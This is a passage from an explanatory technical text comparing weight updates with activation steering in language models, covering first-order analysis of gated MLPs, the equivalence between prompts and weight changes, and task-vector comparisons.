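The best match between weight changes and activation changes comes from Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They used the first-order analysis to decide where to intervene, then trained the activation changes directly on each task instead of computing them from a fine-tuned model's weights.

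They start from the gated MLP that most current language models use. Its matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ expand the input $h$ into a larger vector of intermediate activations $m$, and $W_d$ maps $m$ back to the width of the residual stream. Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ changes the output by approximately

$$W_d\big[\,p \odot (W_g \Delta h) + q \odot (W_u \Delta h)\,\big]$$

while changing the weights changes it by approximately

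$$W_d\big[\,p \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + q \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\,\big] + \Delta W_d\, m$$

Here $p$ and $q$ depend on $h$ but are the same in both expressions. Shifting the input produces no counterpart to the last term, $\Delta W_d\, m$, so Adila and colleagues intervene after the MLP instead. They do this after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, so the intervention can also depend on the outputs of attention and earlier layers.

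The two bracketed parts usually can't match exactly either. A single shift $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g \Delta h = \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u \Delta h = \Delta W_u h$. Because $m$ has more entries than $h$, this gives more equations than unknowns.

Adila and colleagues tested small adapters on six benchmarks of common sense, maths and nested list operations, using four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The adapters change each layer's output $h$ to $h + W_2 W_1 h$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices, so the change depends on the activation. The adapters' average scores were within 0.2–0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters.

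A single fixed vector per layer did worse, averaging 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The gap was largest on tasks where the answer depends on many details of the input. On the nested list operations, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the input-dependent adapters and 65.3% with fixed vectors. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well with fixed vectors (86.6%) as after full fine-tuning (86.4%).

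These scores show that activation changes can do nearly as well as fine-tuning on a task, but not that the two make the same change inside the model. Adila and colleagues also caution that their link between weights and activations is local and may not hold when the changes are large.

#### What each kind of change can't do

Adila and colleagues give a simple case in which the two routes can't replace each other. Suppose a block adds a feature $F(x)$ to its input, as an MLP with a skip connection does, and that $F(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The base model's output $x + F(x)$ is then $2x$ for positive inputs and $x$ for negative ones. Fine-tuning can rescale only $F$, and steering can rescale only the sum:

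| | Output for positive $x$ | Output for negative $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | $2x$ | $x$ |
| Fine-tuning, $x + \alpha F(x)$ | $(1 + \alpha)x$ | $x$ |
| Steering, $\beta(x + F(x))$ | $2\beta x$ | $\beta x$ |
| Both together | any multiple of $x$ | any multiple of $x$ |

If the task is to output $2x$ everywhere, neither fine-tuning nor steering can do it alone. Fine-tuning never changes the output for negative inputs, and steering that doubles the output for negative inputs also doubles it for positive ones. A full model has many layers and other weights to adjust, so this limit on one block doesn't necessarily apply to the whole model.

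When Adila and colleagues trained a weight adapter and an activation adapter together, the two tended to learn the same thing. In Llama 3.2 1B, the shifts they caused in the activations were strongly correlated. The researchers then forced the two adapters to shift the activations in perpendicular directions. This combination beat a slightly larger weight adapter in five of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, which is only modest evidence that real tasks need changes to both weights and activations.

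### A prompt as a change of weights

The algebra also works in reverse. Dherin and colleagues consider what a context, such as a list of worked examples, does to one block of a transformer. Let $a$ be the vector that attention passes to the MLP for a query on its own, $a_C$ the vector it passes when the context is present, and $W$ the MLP's first weight matrix. They look for a change to $W$ that makes the MLP process the query alone as if the context were there. The smallest such change is

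$$\Delta_x W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, multiplying by $a$ gives $(W + \Delta_x W)\,a = W a_C$. The rest of the MLP therefore receives the same values as when the original $W$ is applied to $a_C$, and produces the same output. The change to $W$ has rank one and doesn't affect the result of multiplying $W$ by any input perpendicular to $a$.

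For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix and suppose the context changes $a = (2, 0)$ to $a_C = (2, 2)$. The formula gives the first of these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Another query has $a = (0, 1)$, which the same context changes to $(1, 1)$. The first matrix has no effect on this query. The second matrix works for both queries, but it has rank two. It is also the matrix that swaps two letters in both directions. In Dong and colleagues' simplified model, no injected vector that acts as a single example could provide this matrix.

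Real blocks have skip connections, which carry part of the context's effect past the MLP. Adding a vector to the block's output accounts for this part. For a single query, the effect of a context therefore resembles both kinds of task vector, combining a low-rank change to the weights with a shift in the activations. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same combination for other token positions and blocks. Its tests use small transformers trained on linear regression, and it leaves language models to future work.

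Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to architectures without biases. In a Gemma model, the context has the same effect as rank-one changes to two MLP matrices and a change to a normalisation layer's scale. When they applied these changes layer by layer in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, the edited models produced nearly the same output scores without the prompt as the original models did with it.

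#### What the result proves

For a given query token, there is a weight change that has exactly the same effect as the context. This holds for any prompt, including one with no examples of a task, and also for models with random weights or with recurrent networks in place of attention. Because the result applies to untrained models too, it can't by itself explain how trained models learn from examples.

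Computing the weight change also requires the model to read the context first. Goldwaser and colleagues run the model on the full prompt, record its activations, and compute the change from them. They repeat this for every new token because each needs its own change. Infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output, and in principle changing only the last layer would be enough. The location and form of the change therefore don't show where or how the model works out the task.

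Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they note that this form follows from algebra. Any sequence of weights that starts at $W_0$ and changes by $G_0$, then $G_1$ and so on, can be written as

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta \nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

For a single weight that goes from 1 to 3 to 2, with $\eta = 1$, the losses are $-2W$ and then $W$. We can find these losses without knowing why the weight moved. Real learning by gradient descent requires a loss that measures errors on the task, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

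Some evidence supports a closer connection in special cases. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit weight change equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples. Neither result covers a language model, and Shen and colleagues' objections to hand-chosen weights apply to the first.

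#### One change for every query

A stored weight change can replace a prompt only if it works for all queries. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact change for each of $K$ sample queries and fitted a single matrix to these changes by least squares. They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. With few sample queries, the matrix fitted those queries but worked poorly on new ones, and this gap shrank as $K$ increased to 100.

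The Linear Task Vector of Kwon and colleagues, which multiplies the query's final hidden state by a fitted matrix, is closely related. Both methods fit a linear rule to a context's effect on particular queries, but the Linear Task Vector applies the rule to activations, while the other method stores it as a weight change.

### Comparing the two routes on the same behaviour

Kunda and colleagues also compared vectors derived from weights with vectors extracted from activations. They added each vector at one layer and used the same three styles. The extracted vector was the difference between mean activations on responses with and without the style. For each model, the last column gives the best of the other activation methods, some of which adapt to the input.

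| Model | Derived from weights (%) | Difference of means (%) | Best other activation method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 31.6 | 39.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8 | 26.2 | 31.3 |

The vectors derived from weights did best in all three models, but their lead over the best alternative was large only in Qwen. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deriving vectors from weights, because gradient descent trained the adapters to produce the style, while the difference of means involves no training. Learned Task Vectors, which are trained directly in activation space, also beat extracted ones, so the extra accuracy may come from training in general.

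Changing the weights may have another advantage, because in the earlier comparison on behaviours such as sycophancy, the effects of weight steering often generalised further than those of activation steering. This may be because, as in the linear-layer example, the effect of a weight change can vary with the input, while a fixed vector adds the same shift to every input.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

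Anyone who has both models can measure the activation difference directly, by running them on the same input:

$$\delta_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x;\ \theta_{\text{ft}}) - h_\ell(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The vector $\delta_\ell(x)$ can be computed without derivatives and includes all the effects of curvature. Adding it to the base model's hidden state gives exactly the fine-tuned model's hidden state, so Adila and colleagues use it as an ideal target for steering.

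The average of $\delta_\ell(x)$ over many inputs shows what fine-tuning changed regardless of the input. For example, if a model learned to write in bullet points, the average might contain a general shift towards lists, even on prompts unrelated to the training data. Adding the average to the base model's activations tests whether that shift is enough to produce the behaviour.

Fine-tuning can change activations a lot even when the average difference is small. In the linear layer at the start of this section, the weight change shifts the output by $(2, 4)$ for the input $(3, 1)$ and by $(-2, -4)$ for the input $(1, 3)$, so the average shift is zero. To find such changes, researchers have to look at how the differences vary between inputs as well as at their mean.
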